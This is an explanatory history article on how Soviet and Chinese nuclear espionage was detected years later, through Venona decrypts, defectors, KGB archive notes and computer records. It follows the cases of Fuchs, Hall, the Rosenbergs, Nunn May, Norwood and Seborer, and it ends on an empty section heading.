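# How Nuclear Weapons Espionage Was Detected After the Fact

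## What does it mean to detect nuclear espionage after the fact?

Nuclear weapons espionage is the secret acquisition, by or for a foreign state, of protected information about the design, manufacture or delivery of nuclear weapons. The best-documented cases involve the Soviet Union and China. In the 1940s the Soviet Union obtained plans and data from the Manhattan Project, the American-led project that built the first atomic bombs with the help of British scientists. Several decades later China obtained information about American warheads. US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that it had done so by espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China*. In most of these cases the victim found out years later.

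Nuclear espionage can go unnoticed at the time partly because a spy can copy a design and leave the original in the safe. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, should show up as a shortage the next time someone weighs the stock. A physicist may not even make a paper copy until he gets home, because he can memorize much of the design. The usual word for such an event is therefore a *compromise*, meaning the exposure of protected information to someone not entitled to it, whether or not anyone knows who is responsible.

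A search can still catch the copy on its way out, but only for a short time. In August 1945 the courier Lona Cohen collected papers from Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, and hid them under the tissues in a tissue box. Agents were searching and questioning train passengers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, she pretended to have mislaid her ticket, and the police ended up handing her the box. Once she was on the train, a count of the laboratory's files probably would not have revealed the leak.

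Checks on people also failed in the most famous case. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb project in 1941 and went to the Manhattan Project in 1943. In 1946 he returned to Britain to take a senior post at Harwell, the atomic research establishment. He had developed many of the designs and equations himself, so much of what he gave away was his own work, and he didn't need to open files outside his job. *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British security service, describes an investigation at Harwell that considered pre-war allegations of his communist activity and found nothing incriminating, although he was still spying at the time.

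### What there was to steal

Anyone who wants an atomic bomb has to obtain the nuclear material and then make it explode. Producing the material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, takes very large plants and processes that are hard to get right. Fuchs knew about this side of the work. According to *Atomic Espionage*, a short history at the online Atomic Archive, he made major contributions to the theory of gaseous diffusion, one method of enriching uranium.

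Implosion belongs to the second problem. In implosion, ordinary explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material inward until a chain reaction runs through it. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, worked this way, and so did the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949. *Spies*, a page of the Los Alamos laboratory's history, recounts that Fuchs worked on implosion there and delivered sketches of Fat Man to his courier. Hall also supplied information on implosion. MI5 describes the resulting Soviet weapon as effectively a copy of the American design, though it credits other sources as well as Fuchs.

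A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, has two stages. The *primary*, a kind of atomic bomb, explodes and sets off the *secondary*. Nobody had built such a weapon while Fuchs was spying, and he could pass on only some early information about it. China had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967, so in the 1980s it had less to learn from American designs about the principle than about making the weapon compact. A small warhead can fit on a mobile missile or share a missile with other warheads. The most advanced American example was the W-88, the thermonuclear warhead on the US Navy's Trident II submarine missile. That is why a Chinese document with information about the W-88, handed over in 1995, caused such alarm.

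### Who keeps the secrets and who looks for the thieves

Los Alamos was set up during World War II to build the first atomic bombs, and it has designed nuclear weapons ever since. Lawrence Livermore, in California, has been the second American design laboratory since 1952. The Department of Energy owns both laboratories and is responsible for their security. Since March 2000 it has done this through the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the department. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage inside the United States, a task President Roosevelt assigned jointly to the FBI and Army and Navy intelligence in June 1939. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, gathers intelligence abroad, so it is more likely than the FBI to come across another government's papers.

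Codebreakers matter as much as any of these in the Soviet cases. In 1943, US Army codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia, who worked for a forerunner of the National Security Agency (NSA), began a programme later named Venona. The US-British programme ran until 1980 and decrypted some of the Soviet intelligence cables of the 1940s.

These bodies did not automatically share what they knew. The codebreakers read a cable related to the atomic bomb in December 1946, but the Army did not tell the FBI's liaison officer that it had broken into Soviet espionage traffic until around the beginning of September 1947. The CIA received its first translations in 1953. So a statement that "the United States knew" by some date often means that a handful of people in one building knew, while the people with the power to question a suspect did not.

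### Four dates in the case of Klaus Fuchs

Accounts of espionage often say that a theft "came to light" in a certain year. That may be the year the victim first recognised a sign of it, the year a spy was identified, or the year the case was made public. Writers sometimes measure the delay from the theft to whichever date is most convenient. In Fuchs's case, these dates differ by several years.

Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union repeatedly over about seven years, so the theft has no single date. MI5 places his offer to the Soviet side in late 1941, while *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for MI5's prosecution file, gives 1942. He continued until 1949, moving from the British project to the American one and back.

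The first recognised sign is harder to pin down, and there are at least three candidates. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and revealed that the Soviets had penetrated the Manhattan Project. On 20 December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the chief translator at Arlington Hall, read part of a Soviet cable that listed leading scientists working on the bomb. Benson and Warner (1996), in *Venona*, a joint volume of the CIA and the NSA, date that cable to 2 December 1944, two years before anyone could read it. Neither of these signs pointed to Fuchs. The messages that did, in which he appears under the cover names REST and CHARLES, yielded to the codebreakers between 1947 and 1949. (A *cover name* is the false name by which an intelligence service refers to a source in its own messages.)

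The *detection lag* is the time between a theft and the first evidence of it that the victim recognises. An undeciphered telegram in an Army file does not count, because it could not prompt anyone to act. The length of the lag also depends on what the evidence has to show. Counting from 1942, it took about three years to find evidence that the project had leaked at all, and between five and seven to find evidence that Fuchs's reports had reached Moscow. Fuchs kept passing secrets until 1949, more than two years after Gardner read the list of scientists.

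Investigators identified Fuchs in 1949. The NSA's *Venona Story* dates the identification to the summer, and Benson and Warner date it to September, while MI5 was intercepting his mail and telephone calls from July. The dates most likely differ because investigators were narrowing a list of suspects, at one point to Fuchs and his fellow physicist Rudolf Peierls, and did not become certain on any single day.

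Fuchs confessed on 24 January 1950, according to Benson and Warner. Time gives the date as 27 January and places the confession at the War Office in London, so the spoken admission and the formal statement may have fallen on different days. *What's the Context* (2020), by British government historians, dates his arrest to February and his fourteen-year sentence to 1 March. The public thus learned of Fuchs within months of his identification, but it did not learn how the authorities had found him until much later, because the US government did not release the first Venona translations until July 1995.

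Using the date a case became public as the date of detection can be badly misleading, as Theodore Hall's case shows. He offered to spy for the Soviets in the autumn of 1944. In 1949 or 1950, Gardner translated a message describing his recruitment, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. Most people heard of him only after the releases of 1995. Counting from the theft to public disclosure gives a delay of half a century, but the codebreakers needed only five or six years. The gap was smaller in the W-88 affair, where the document reached US intelligence in 1995 and the press in 1999.

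### Knowing, naming and proving

*Detection* means learning that a compromise has happened. *Attribution* means establishing who was responsible. Proving it in court is a further step that depends on rules of evidence and on what a government is willing to say in public. Many cases stop before completing all three steps, and some reach court without following them in order.

Fuchs's case has all three, though only just. His conviction "rested solely" on his confession, according to the National Archives. The investigation itself produced no evidence of his espionage, despite months of opening his letters and tapping his calls. The decrypted cables could not be used in court without revealing that the codebreakers had read them. MI5 therefore set out to persuade him to confess, and he did. If he had kept silent, his case might well have ended like Hall's.

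In Hall's case, the government detected the espionage and attributed it to him but could not prove it. OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, part of the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, explains that the government had too little evidence to corroborate the cables and considered the Venona secret too valuable to reveal in open court. Harry Gold, the courier who had collected secrets from Fuchs, could not identify Hall. The government never prosecuted Hall, who moved to Britain, worked as a biophysicist and died in 1999.

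Other compromises have never been traced to a person. Some of the sources in the Venona cables appear in only a handful of decrypted messages, too few to identify them, and OSTI notes that their identities remain unknown. Attribution can also come decades late. *The fourth atomic spy*, by the Los Alamos laboratory's historians Carr and McGehee (2021), reports that historians confirmed a fourth wartime spy there, Oscar Seborer, only in September 2019.

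Even when a cable establishes beyond doubt that someone talked, it can leave considerable doubt about who did and with what intent. Benson (1995), in an internal history of Venona for the NSA, opens with a formal notice that a name in Soviet intelligence traffic is not certain proof of secret or illegal dealings, and that nobody should use the study as a basis for legal action. Some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and others may have been cooperating with the FBI. Even President Roosevelt had a cover name, KAPITAN.

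The Chinese cases have the same gaps. After China apparently obtained data on the neutron bomb from Livermore around 1980, the FBI investigated a scientist there for two years. He lost his job but was never charged, for lack of evidence. Another physicist, Peter Lee, admitted in a plea bargain in December 1997 that he had given Chinese scientists classified information in January 1985. Prosecutors still brought no espionage charge, in part because the Department of Energy had since declassified the laser work and because the Navy did not want an open discussion of a radar technology he had also described. The government left Hall alone for a reason similar to the Navy's, because a trial would have exposed more of what it was trying to protect.

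A conviction may not explain the compromise that prompted the investigation. The FBI's search for the source of the W-88 information led to Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling national defence information. The government never charged him with espionage, and his plea did not explain how the W-88 data had reached China.

### The five routes

A *detection route* is the kind of evidence that first shows a compromise. Five of them account for the main nuclear cases.

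| Detection route | Main case | Origin of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted cables | Klaus Fuchs and other spies in the Manhattan Project | Soviet telegrams |
| Defectors and archives | Igor Gouzenko, who defected in Ottawa in 1945 | Soviet embassy messages and a clerk's knowledge |
| Inference from nuclear tests | China's tests before its moratorium of July 1996 | Chinese explosions |
| A document handed over | The Chinese document of 1988 with W-88 information | A Chinese paper |
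| Computer records | Wen Ho Lee's copying of files at Los Alamos | The laboratory's own computers |

An investigation along one route can lead to another. Suspicions about the W-88 prompted American analysts to re-examine Chinese tests they already knew about. In the first four rows, the evidence came from the country that had taken the secrets, so the victim had to wait for a coding mistake, a change of allegiance, a test or a gift. Only the computer records were in the victim's possession from the start, and the FBI became interested in Lee through the inquiry into the Chinese document.

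## How did decrypted Soviet cables identify the Manhattan Project spies?

In the 1940s, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent their important messages to Moscow as enciphered telegrams through commercial telegraph companies, and sent bulky documents in the diplomatic bag. David Hatch (2022), the NSA's historian, explains in *VENONA* that under wartime censorship the authorities received two copies of every foreign telegram and passed one copy of any in cipher to the Army's codebreakers. By 1943 the codebreakers had thousands of Soviet telegrams at Arlington Hall. The telegrams would still be unreadable today if the Soviets had made their cipher properly.

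### Two layers of digits

A Soviet code clerk first used a codebook to replace each common word or phrase with a four-digit number. For English names he used a "spell table", which turned letters into numbers. Anyone with a copy of the codebook could have turned these digits back into Russian, so the clerk added a second string of digits, the *key*, from a *one-time pad*. This was a booklet of random digits, with sixty groups of five on each page, and only the sender and the receiver were supposed to have a copy. He added digit by digit without carrying, so that 7 plus 8 gave 5 rather than 15. The clerk at the other end subtracted the same key without borrowing and looked up the results in his codebook.

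If the key is random and never reused, this cipher is strictly unbreakable. Every message of the right length has some key that would have produced the digits on the telegram, so the digits give no reason to prefer one message to another. Even a stolen codebook doesn't help, which is apparently why the KGB (to use the service's later name) kept its code in use until late 1943, after Finnish troops had found a scorched codebook at the Soviet consulate in Petsamo in June 1941.

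The mistake was in the manufacture of the pads. Benson and Warner report that for a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into pads for different users, often under different page numbers. Nobody knows why, although the German invasion had put the Soviet state under great strain. Each clerk correctly used each page once and had no way of knowing that a clerk in another office would use the same page.

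### Why a reused page was fatal

Suppose a KGB clerk in New York needs to send the digits 27046, a clerk at a Soviet trade office needs to send 61520, and both encrypt them with the same five digits of key.

| | KGB clerk | Trade clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Digits from the codebook | 27046 | 61520 |
| Key from the pad | 58193 | 58193 |
| Digits on the telegram | 75139 | 19613 |

An American codebreaker has only the bottom row. She subtracts one number from the other, again without carrying, and gets 66526. Subtracting 61520 from 27046, the two numbers she has never seen, gives the same result because the key was in both telegrams and cancels out: (A + K) − (B + K) = A − B. She now has the difference between two pieces of coded language, and language has predictable patterns.

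She can now guess. If trade telegrams use the word coded as 61520 all the time, she tries it in the second message. Adding 61520 to the difference gives 27046 for the first message. If 27046 is also a number that turns up often in KGB messages, her guess is probably right, and she can recover that piece of key as well, since 19613 minus 61520 is 58193. A wrong guess would usually produce a number that fits nowhere. One success proves little, but a run of good guesses down a whole page can hardly be luck. (Real code groups had four digits and straddled the five-digit blocks of the pad, which made the bookkeeping worse without changing the principle.)

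The same subtraction also shows which telegrams used the same key page. All 100,000 possible five-digit differences are equally likely when the keys are unrelated, but when the key is the same, the differences between common words recur, and the result is 00000 wherever both clerks wrote the same thing in the same place. Codebreakers still had to compare thousands of telegrams to find these patterns.

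### From digits to words

Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, started work on the Soviet cables on 1 February 1943. Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence had ordered the work, apparently because he feared that Moscow might make a separate peace with Berlin. Clarke was not looking for spies. Grabeel and her colleagues spent months sorting the telegrams and found five cipher systems, the largest of which carried messages about trade and American war supplies. That autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found evidence of duplicate key pages in the trade messages.

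In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and others found the same pad pages in a second system, which later turned out to be the KGB's. On 1 May 1944 Moscow's clerks had begun sending the pad page number undisguised, so the codebreakers knew where to look for a match. Benson and Warner suspect that a warning prompted the change. Lauchlin Currie, a White House aide, had apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code, and the new procedure looks like a cosmetic fix to satisfy somebody senior.

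Removing the key left bare code numbers, and Arlington Hall had no codebook for them. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed one by working out each number's meaning from where it appeared. He read his first phrase on 31 July 1946. Late that year he solved the spell table, which let him start reading names in English, and on 20 December he read the list of atomic scientists. The NSA insists that he and his colleagues had no captured codebook to help them before 1953, but they may have had other help. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, recalls that in 1948 he gave Gardner, at his request, copies of Russian commercial messages from 1944, and that two weeks later Gardner was more excited than Lamphere ever saw him again. This is compatible with the NSA's account, because the first breaks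 came before 1948 and the copies were not codebooks.

Most of the traffic stayed closed. The NSA gives these shares for KGB messages to Moscow:

| Sending office and year | Share readable |
|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| New York, 1943 | 15% |
| New York, 1944 | 49% |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |

Codebreakers could read 23 of the nearly 1,300 messages from 1942, and even a "readable" message could have long gaps. How much they could read depended on when Soviet offices used the duplicated pages and which codebook they were using, so the most readable year was not necessarily the year of the most spying. Fuchs spent 1944 in the United States, and the messages the Americans could read best were from that year and from the office he reported through. A telegram of 10 August 1941 from the London office of Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, recorded his earlier spying in Britain. It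 described renewed contact with him and what he had told the GRU about early work on the bomb, which puts his first reports somewhat earlier than MI5 does. But the codebreakers did not detect reused key in GRU traffic until 1952, when he was already in prison.

### REST, CHARLES and Klaus Fuchs

The codebreakers' own summary of the case is AFSA (1950), produced by the Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over their work the year before. It traces the identification of Fuchs to a series of messages dated from 15 June to 14 November 1944. The New York office called its source REST in the earlier messages and renamed him CHARLES in October. Soviet offices told each other about new cover names by telegram, and Gardner could read some of these lists, which could help link a source's old and new names. In a list of 2 September 1944, for instance, a source called ANTENNA became LIBERAL.

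The cable of 15 June mentioned a document from REST numbered MSN-12. British scientists working on gaseous diffusion in New York numbered their papers in an MSN series, and Fuchs had written MSN-12. This was a strong lead, but it did not prove that Fuchs was REST. Anyone with a copy of the paper could have passed it on, and Fuchs's colleague Rudolf Peierls remained a possible suspect.

Their travel distinguished Fuchs from Peierls. According to another cable, the source had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had officially visited the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory in late 1944, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos. Fuchs also had a sister in the United States, Kristel Heineman. Spartacus Educational's *Venona Project*, a secondary account, adds that the scientist was born abroad and that, according to one message, his sister was at an American university.

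The investigators could narrow the suspects to one man because they could check each of these details against a record made for another purpose, such as a numbered report or the record of an official journey. None of the details would have convicted anybody, since several people had read the paper and many scientists travelled to Chicago.

Investigators then had to get Fuchs to talk without telling him how they knew. According to The New York Review of Books, he first confided to Henry Arnold, a Harwell security officer he was friendly with, his worry that he would lose his post once his close connections with East Germany were known. He soon volunteered the whole story.

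### From Fuchs to the Rosenbergs

Fuchs had known his American courier only as "Raymond". The man appeared in the cables as GUS or GOOSE, and later as ARNAUD. Lamphere knew that the courier had some training in chemistry but, as he recalled, New York had fifty thousand or more chemists, and the physical description seemed to fit about two million American men. AFSA reports that the cables narrowed the field when the FBI combined them with what Fuchs and his sister had said under questioning. On 22 May 1950 Lamphere, who had come to London to question Fuchs, showed him photographs of a chemist named Harry Gold, whom Fuchs recognised as Raymond. The FBI arrested Gold in Philadelphia the same day, and he confessed.

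Gold led the FBI to David Greenglass, an Army machinist who had worked at Los Alamos. Lamphere had suspected since February that CALIBRE, a cover name in the cables, belonged to an enlisted man at the laboratory, and Gold's information helped identify him as Greenglass. Greenglass confessed on 15 June and implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer. The FBI questioned Rosenberg the next day, followed him for a month and arrested him on 17 July.

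In an August 1947 report, Gardner noted an unidentified source called LIBERAL, whose wife was named Ethel, was 29 years old and had perhaps been married for five years. In late June 1950, the FBI matched LIBERAL to the known facts about Rosenberg.

The confessions confirmed the cables, gave prosecutors witnesses who could appear in court, and exposed people whom the codebreakers had missed. AFSA describes Morton Sobell, arrested on Gold's information, as the only active member of the ring who did not appear in the messages. But each step depended on somebody's willingness to talk, and Rosenberg refused. In August 1950, AFSA's analysts were still trying to identify one of his contacts, cover-named CHESTER. They had a possible name but wrote that Rosenberg's silence left no satisfactory basis for arresting or even questioning the man.

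### The price of secrecy

Theodore Hall was probably the easiest atomic spy to identify. In a message of 12 November 1944, the New York office spelled out his name because it had not yet given him a cover name, and reported that he had handed over an account of Los Alamos with a list of its key people. The message also named his friend Saville Sax, who had advised him to do it. Yet in August 1950 AFSA concluded that the FBI could not arrest either man because there was no evidence against them outside the messages. They had dealt with Soviet officers directly, so Gold and Greenglass could not inform on them, and Hall did not confess as Fuchs had.

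Most of the cover names that remain unidentified in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer, according to the NSA. The codebreakers never identified the source on the atomic project who appears as FOGEL and then as PERS. Notes from the KGB's archives have since supplied some of the missing names, and the Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev’s Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) matches the notes to the cables.

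From the start, the Army shared the decrypts with the FBI on condition that the Bureau never disclose that the code had been broken or use the messages as evidence, Hatch explains. When prosecutors tried Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst and the first person arrested on a Venona lead, Lamphere had to testify that suspicion had come from a reliable "confidential informant". In February 1956 Alan Belmont, one of the FBI's most senior officials, examined whether prosecutors could use the messages in court, as Walter and Miriam Schneir recount in The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, but the messages stayed secret for almost forty more years.

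Secrecy could harm a defendant as well as the prosecution. According to AFSA's 1950 memo summarising a cable of 27 November 1944, Ethel Rosenberg knew about her husband's work but "due to ill health she did not engage in the work herself". The analysts wrote this just after her arrest. The government executed her with her husband in June 1953. Her sons argue that the memo proves she was not a spy, as the Associated Press' *Declassified memo from U.S. codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg’s Cold War spy case* (2024) reports. Hatch, by contrast, writes that the government knew from the decrypts that both husband and wife were guilty. The memo doesn't quite settle the question, because it paraphrases one Soviet officer's description, and the line between knowing about espionage and helping with it can be unclear. Still, a defence lawyer would have wanted the jury to hear that description,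 but secrecy meant that none could ask for it.

In early 1949, a small joint centre of Army, Navy and CIA officers asked for more of Gardner's reports. Clarke apparently told his staff to send nothing. Benson and Warner think the restrictions almost certainly made the Americans miss some opportunities to use the material. They have also found no definite evidence that anyone briefed President Truman, who kept insisting in public that wartime espionage had been insignificant. The public argued over Soviet spying without seeing the cables, which held the best evidence for either side. Some people suspected that known spies were still at large, and others that the government was making scapegoats of the accused.

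### What Moscow knew

By then the KGB knew about the programme. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist who had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s, had joined Arlington Hall's Russian section in 1945. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the names of the atomic scientists from the December 1944 cable. Weisband moved freely around the section and could have told Moscow by 1947 that his colleagues were reading KGB messages.

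Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, arrived in Washington as liaison officer in autumn 1949. He regularly received translations of the decrypted cables, so he could tell Moscow which ones had been read. OSTI dates the Soviet discovery of Venona to his warning in 1949. Benson and Warner date it earlier because of Weisband, though they think his first reports were probably sketchy. Notes from a KGB file on Guy Burgess, a fellow Soviet agent, indicate that Philby knew by late September 1949 that the British and Americans believed CHARLES was Fuchs.

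In October Moscow began advising American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. Lona Cohen, the courier who had carried Hall's papers out of New Mexico, escaped with her husband Morris. Fuchs did not escape. MI5 was by then tapping his telephone, so even warning him would have been risky. The KGB, like the FBI, also had a source to protect, and if Fuchs had fled suddenly, the British might have asked who had tipped him off.

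Moscow could not take back the telegrams it had already sent. Its clerks had used most of the duplicated pages, and the Americans had the messages on file. A better cipher would protect future traffic but not agents whose details had gone out in 1944. The cables also helped expose Weisband, the spy among the codebreakers. A cover name in them led the FBI to a man who pointed to Jones Orin York, and in April 1950 York named Weisband as his former handler. AFSA suspended Weisband in May. He denied everything, and the government never prosecuted him for espionage, though he served a year for contempt of court after missing a grand jury hearing.

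### Did the FBI find what it already believed?

The most serious objection to Venona as evidence concerns how cover names were matched to people. Gardner gave the FBI translations, and in return Lamphere gave him background information and the FBI's identifications, which the analysts recorded in footnotes to the translations. A later reader can easily mistake such an identification for something the codebreakers found in the cable, and cite it as independent support for the suspicion that produced it. The Schneirs describe the FBI as a full partner in the decoding, which would make it a poor independent check. CIA's *Selected Venona Messages* notes that a cover name may be unidentified in one footnote and identified in another, usually later, one.

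The translations contained mistakes. In April 1948 Gardner translated part of a message as a description of ANTENNA. Two years later his colleagues recovered the missing opening and found that ANTENNA, who was Rosenberg, had been describing a friend he hoped to recruit. On another translation, somebody crossed out Greenglass as BUMBLEBEE and wrote in the journalist Walter Lippmann. The KGB sometimes gave the same cover name to different people, and Benson and Warner also list BUMBLEBEE among Greenglass's names.

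The best-known dispute is over the identity of ALES, and it does not involve the bomb. The FBI decided in 1950 that ALES was Alger Hiss, a former State Department official. John Lowenthal compares the description of ALES with the undisputed facts about Hiss and argues that the FBI was wrong. He also points to a 1943 cable that uses Hiss's real name, at a time when Soviet officers normally used cover names for their spies. The NSA says in its history only that ALES was "probably Hiss".

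Historians of the programme don't deny that information flowed both ways. Benson and Warner describe the work as a slow weighing of evidence for and against competing hypotheses. The order of events in their account and the NSA's is stronger evidence that Gardner was not fitting the text to a suspect. He wrote down LIBERAL's wife's name, her age and the length of her marriage in August 1947, when nobody had a suspect. He had not yet met Lamphere, and the FBI did not match LIBERAL to Julius Rosenberg until almost three years later. OSTI also points out that no detective work is needed when a Soviet officer gives a person's real name in a message before assigning a cover name, as happened with Hall.

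Fuchs's identification passes the same test. An MI5 inquiry had cleared him while he was still spying, so the analysts had no settled suspicion to read into the cables, and the number on his paper dated from 1944. Greenglass's identification is less clear-cut because Gold's information contributed to the match, although Lamphere had guessed that the spy was an enlisted man three months before Gold's arrest. The objection is stronger against identifications that rest on a few phrases of description. It is strongest when Venona is used to vindicate an informer whose statements had helped the FBI identify the cover names.

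## What did defectors and opened archives reveal that the cables had not?

A decrypted cable usually gave the codebreakers a cover name and a few details. Soviet officers kept the real names and the agents' files in safes in their embassies and in Moscow. A *defector*, a member of an intelligence service or government who changes sides, can bring out some of this material and explain it. Soviet military intelligence officers in Ottawa called passports "shoes", the Canadian Communist Party "the Corporation" and the KGB "the Neighbour", according to the Royal Commission (1946) that Canada set up to investigate them. A codebreaker could correctly recover the word "shoes" without knowing that it meant passports.

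### Igor Gouzenko and Alan Nunn May

Gouzenko knew this vocabulary because he enciphered and deciphered the telegrams. He had come to Ottawa in June 1943 as cipher clerk to Colonel Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché, who ran a spy network for the GRU. He worked in a secret wing of the embassy, behind a double steel door, where a safe held the agents' records and Zabotin's diary. His superiors wanted to send him home after he made several small mistakes at work. On the night of 5 September 1945 he left with more than a hundred documents.

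Nobody had to decrypt these papers. They included telegrams in plain Russian and notes handwritten by Soviet officers and their Canadian agents. In some places an officer had crossed out a real name and written a cover name instead, leaving both legible.

One of the agents was Alan Nunn May, codenamed ALEK, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada since 1943. On 9 August 1945, the day Nagasaki was bombed, Zabotin reported to Moscow that a laboratory worker in Montreal had asked May whether it was worth handing over information on the atomic bomb. May, already a Soviet source, had advised against it.

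The National Archives records that the authorities confronted Nunn May after he returned to Britain, and he confessed. He did so in February 1946, and on 1 May a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, less than eight months after Gouzenko left the embassy. The case against Fuchs took more than three years from the time Gardner read the list of scientists.

The British needed Nunn May's confession, as they did Fuchs's. According to *What Gouzenko Said About ELLI*, an independent researcher's essay, the police had hoped to catch Nunn May handing over documents but never did. Gouzenko's evidence was easier to use than Venona in one respect. The Soviets knew at once that he had gone, so confronting a suspect did not give away the source.

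Gouzenko's papers also left large gaps. They did not explain how Nunn May had become a spy. Files opened much later name his recruiter as Engelbert Broda, an Austrian communist who worked with him at a Cambridge laboratory in 1942, according to News Sniffer's *Mystery over UK atomic spy solved*. Researchers still argue over ELLI, a cover name that Gouzenko reported. He could say little about the KGB's atomic sources, such as Hall and Greenglass, because the embassy's five cipher clerks served different branches and each used a cipher unknown to the others.

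### Vasili Mitrokhin and Melita Norwood

Vasili Mitrokhin's material arrived much longer after the events it described. He had worked for the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate from 1948 to 1984 and had secretly made notes from its files. On 24 March 1992 he went to the British embassy in a Baltic capital as a *walk-in*, a person who offers information to an intelligence service unasked. He had already offered his information to the Americans without success.

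*The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, describes Mitrokhin's material as ten typed chapters on KGB operations in different parts of the world, plus 27 envelopes and 107 exercise books of handwritten notes. The American chapter alone ran to 800 pages. He had no original KGB documents. The Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, brought him and his family to Britain and eventually passed more than 3,500 reports based on his notes to 36 countries.

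One of the spies in the notes, cover-named HOLA, was Melita Norwood. She was secretary to the chairman of the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association, which did secret work on metals for Britain's nuclear reactors. Most people first heard of her on 11 September 1999, when she was in her late eighties and The Times named her in its serialisation of a book based on the notes.

When officials vetted her in 1945 for access to secret papers, MI5 raised doubts about her communist associations. Further inquiries didn't substantiate the doubts, so she got her clearance. She lost authorised access in 1949, when the association's secret contract ended. Officials revoked her clearance in 1951 and refused her another in 1962. MI5's concerns had been about her politics until 1965, when it received information about espionage. In 1966 it concluded from Venona that she was the spy TINA.

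*Espionage*, an article in The Independent from the time of TINA's exposure, dates the British and American services' knowledge of her to 1945. The telegram was sent that year, but no one could read it until later. The same article reports that the police almost caught her in 1938, when they rounded up a spy ring based at Woolwich Arsenal. If so, the first missed opportunity to catch her came before Britain had a bomb project.

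Vasili Mitrokhin's notes reached MI5's spy investigators in June 1992. They confirmed MI5's 1966 conclusion that Melita Norwood had been a spy and added some details, including a civil servant she was said to have recruited in 1967. The notes mainly changed what the public knew about her.

MI5 never questioned Melita Norwood. In the 1960s an interview would have revealed what MI5 knew and put other investigations at risk. In 1992 it feared for Mitrokhin's security and for leads to spies who were still active. When those worries eased in 1993, its legal adviser thought Mitrokhin's notes would very probably be inadmissible in court, that a hard-line communist was unlikely to incriminate herself, and that MI5 might be criticised for harassing an old lady. The case then "slipped out of sight" for almost five years.

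In March 1999 MI5 finally consulted the Attorney General. He replied that the last opportunity to prosecute Norwood had been in 1992, and that a court would now regard a prosecution as an abuse of process because the authorities had known about her for so long. That August she admitted to a BBC journalist, David Rose, that she was HOLA. The committee called it a serious failure not to have consulted the government's law officers in 1993. It was reasonable for MI5 to wait in 1992, since living spies could still do damage, but that doesn't explain the five years that followed.

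### Alexander Vassiliev's notebooks and Oscar Seborer

Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, had official permission to read files in the KGB's archive in the mid-1990s under a book deal between an American publisher and the Russian intelligence service. He could take notes but not make copies. His notebooks, with more than a thousand pages of extracts and summaries, became public in 2009.

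*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes an extract about a 1947 message in which KGB headquarters told its new officers in the United States to get back in touch with a group of sources that included three brothers. One brother, GODSEND, had been at Los Alamos and had supplied information about the bomb. The Venona codebreakers had never decrypted this message. It would not have been enough to identify him anyway, because he was apparently at university by then, like many thousands of other young men who had left the Manhattan Project.

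The name Seborer was in the FBI's files. Jack Childs carried money and messages for the American Communist Party, and from 1952 he also reported to the FBI, in an operation called SOLO. In November 1954 he travelled to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York. Childs overheard a Canadian communist ask Needleman how to spell "Seborer".

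Needleman revealed the rest very reluctantly over the following year. He wanted news of two brothers who had gone to Moscow and not been heard from since. In September 1955 he told Childs that Oscar had been in New Mexico, and lost his temper when Childs asked for more. In November he wrote down four names, noted next to Oscar's that he had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and then burned the paper.

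Oscar Seborer was an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering. He worked at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium site in Tennessee, and was at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. At the first atomic test he was in a unit that monitored ground shock. He later worked on sonar for the Navy, where his superiors considered him a security risk because of his communist associations, but nobody accused him of spying. He sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart in July 1951, more than three years before the FBI first heard of their espionage.

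While the brothers were in Moscow, the FBI avoided openly questioning their friends and colleagues because word would have got back to Needleman, who might have guessed that Childs was an informant. It made discreet inquiries instead, using a worried relative's letter to the State Department as its excuse. It showed pictures of the Seborers to Harry Gold and David Greenglass, who didn't recognise them. In 1964 a senior FBI official refused to close the case, but the Seborers had little to fear from it. Oscar died in Moscow in 2015.

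Klehr and Haynes found the story in a few dozen pages among tens of thousands that the FBI had released in 2011. They do not know what Seborer gave away. The "formula" sounds important, but the KGB's 1947 message describes his group as hardly used. They suggest that he had earlier passed information to the GRU, which would explain the discrepancy, but they admit that the evidence is circumstantial. They also infer from a Soviet decoration he received in 1964 that his contribution mattered, and their source for the decoration is a post on a Russian web forum. Carr and McGehee find that documents at Los Alamos contradict claims that he was the most damaging spy there.

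### George Koval's medal

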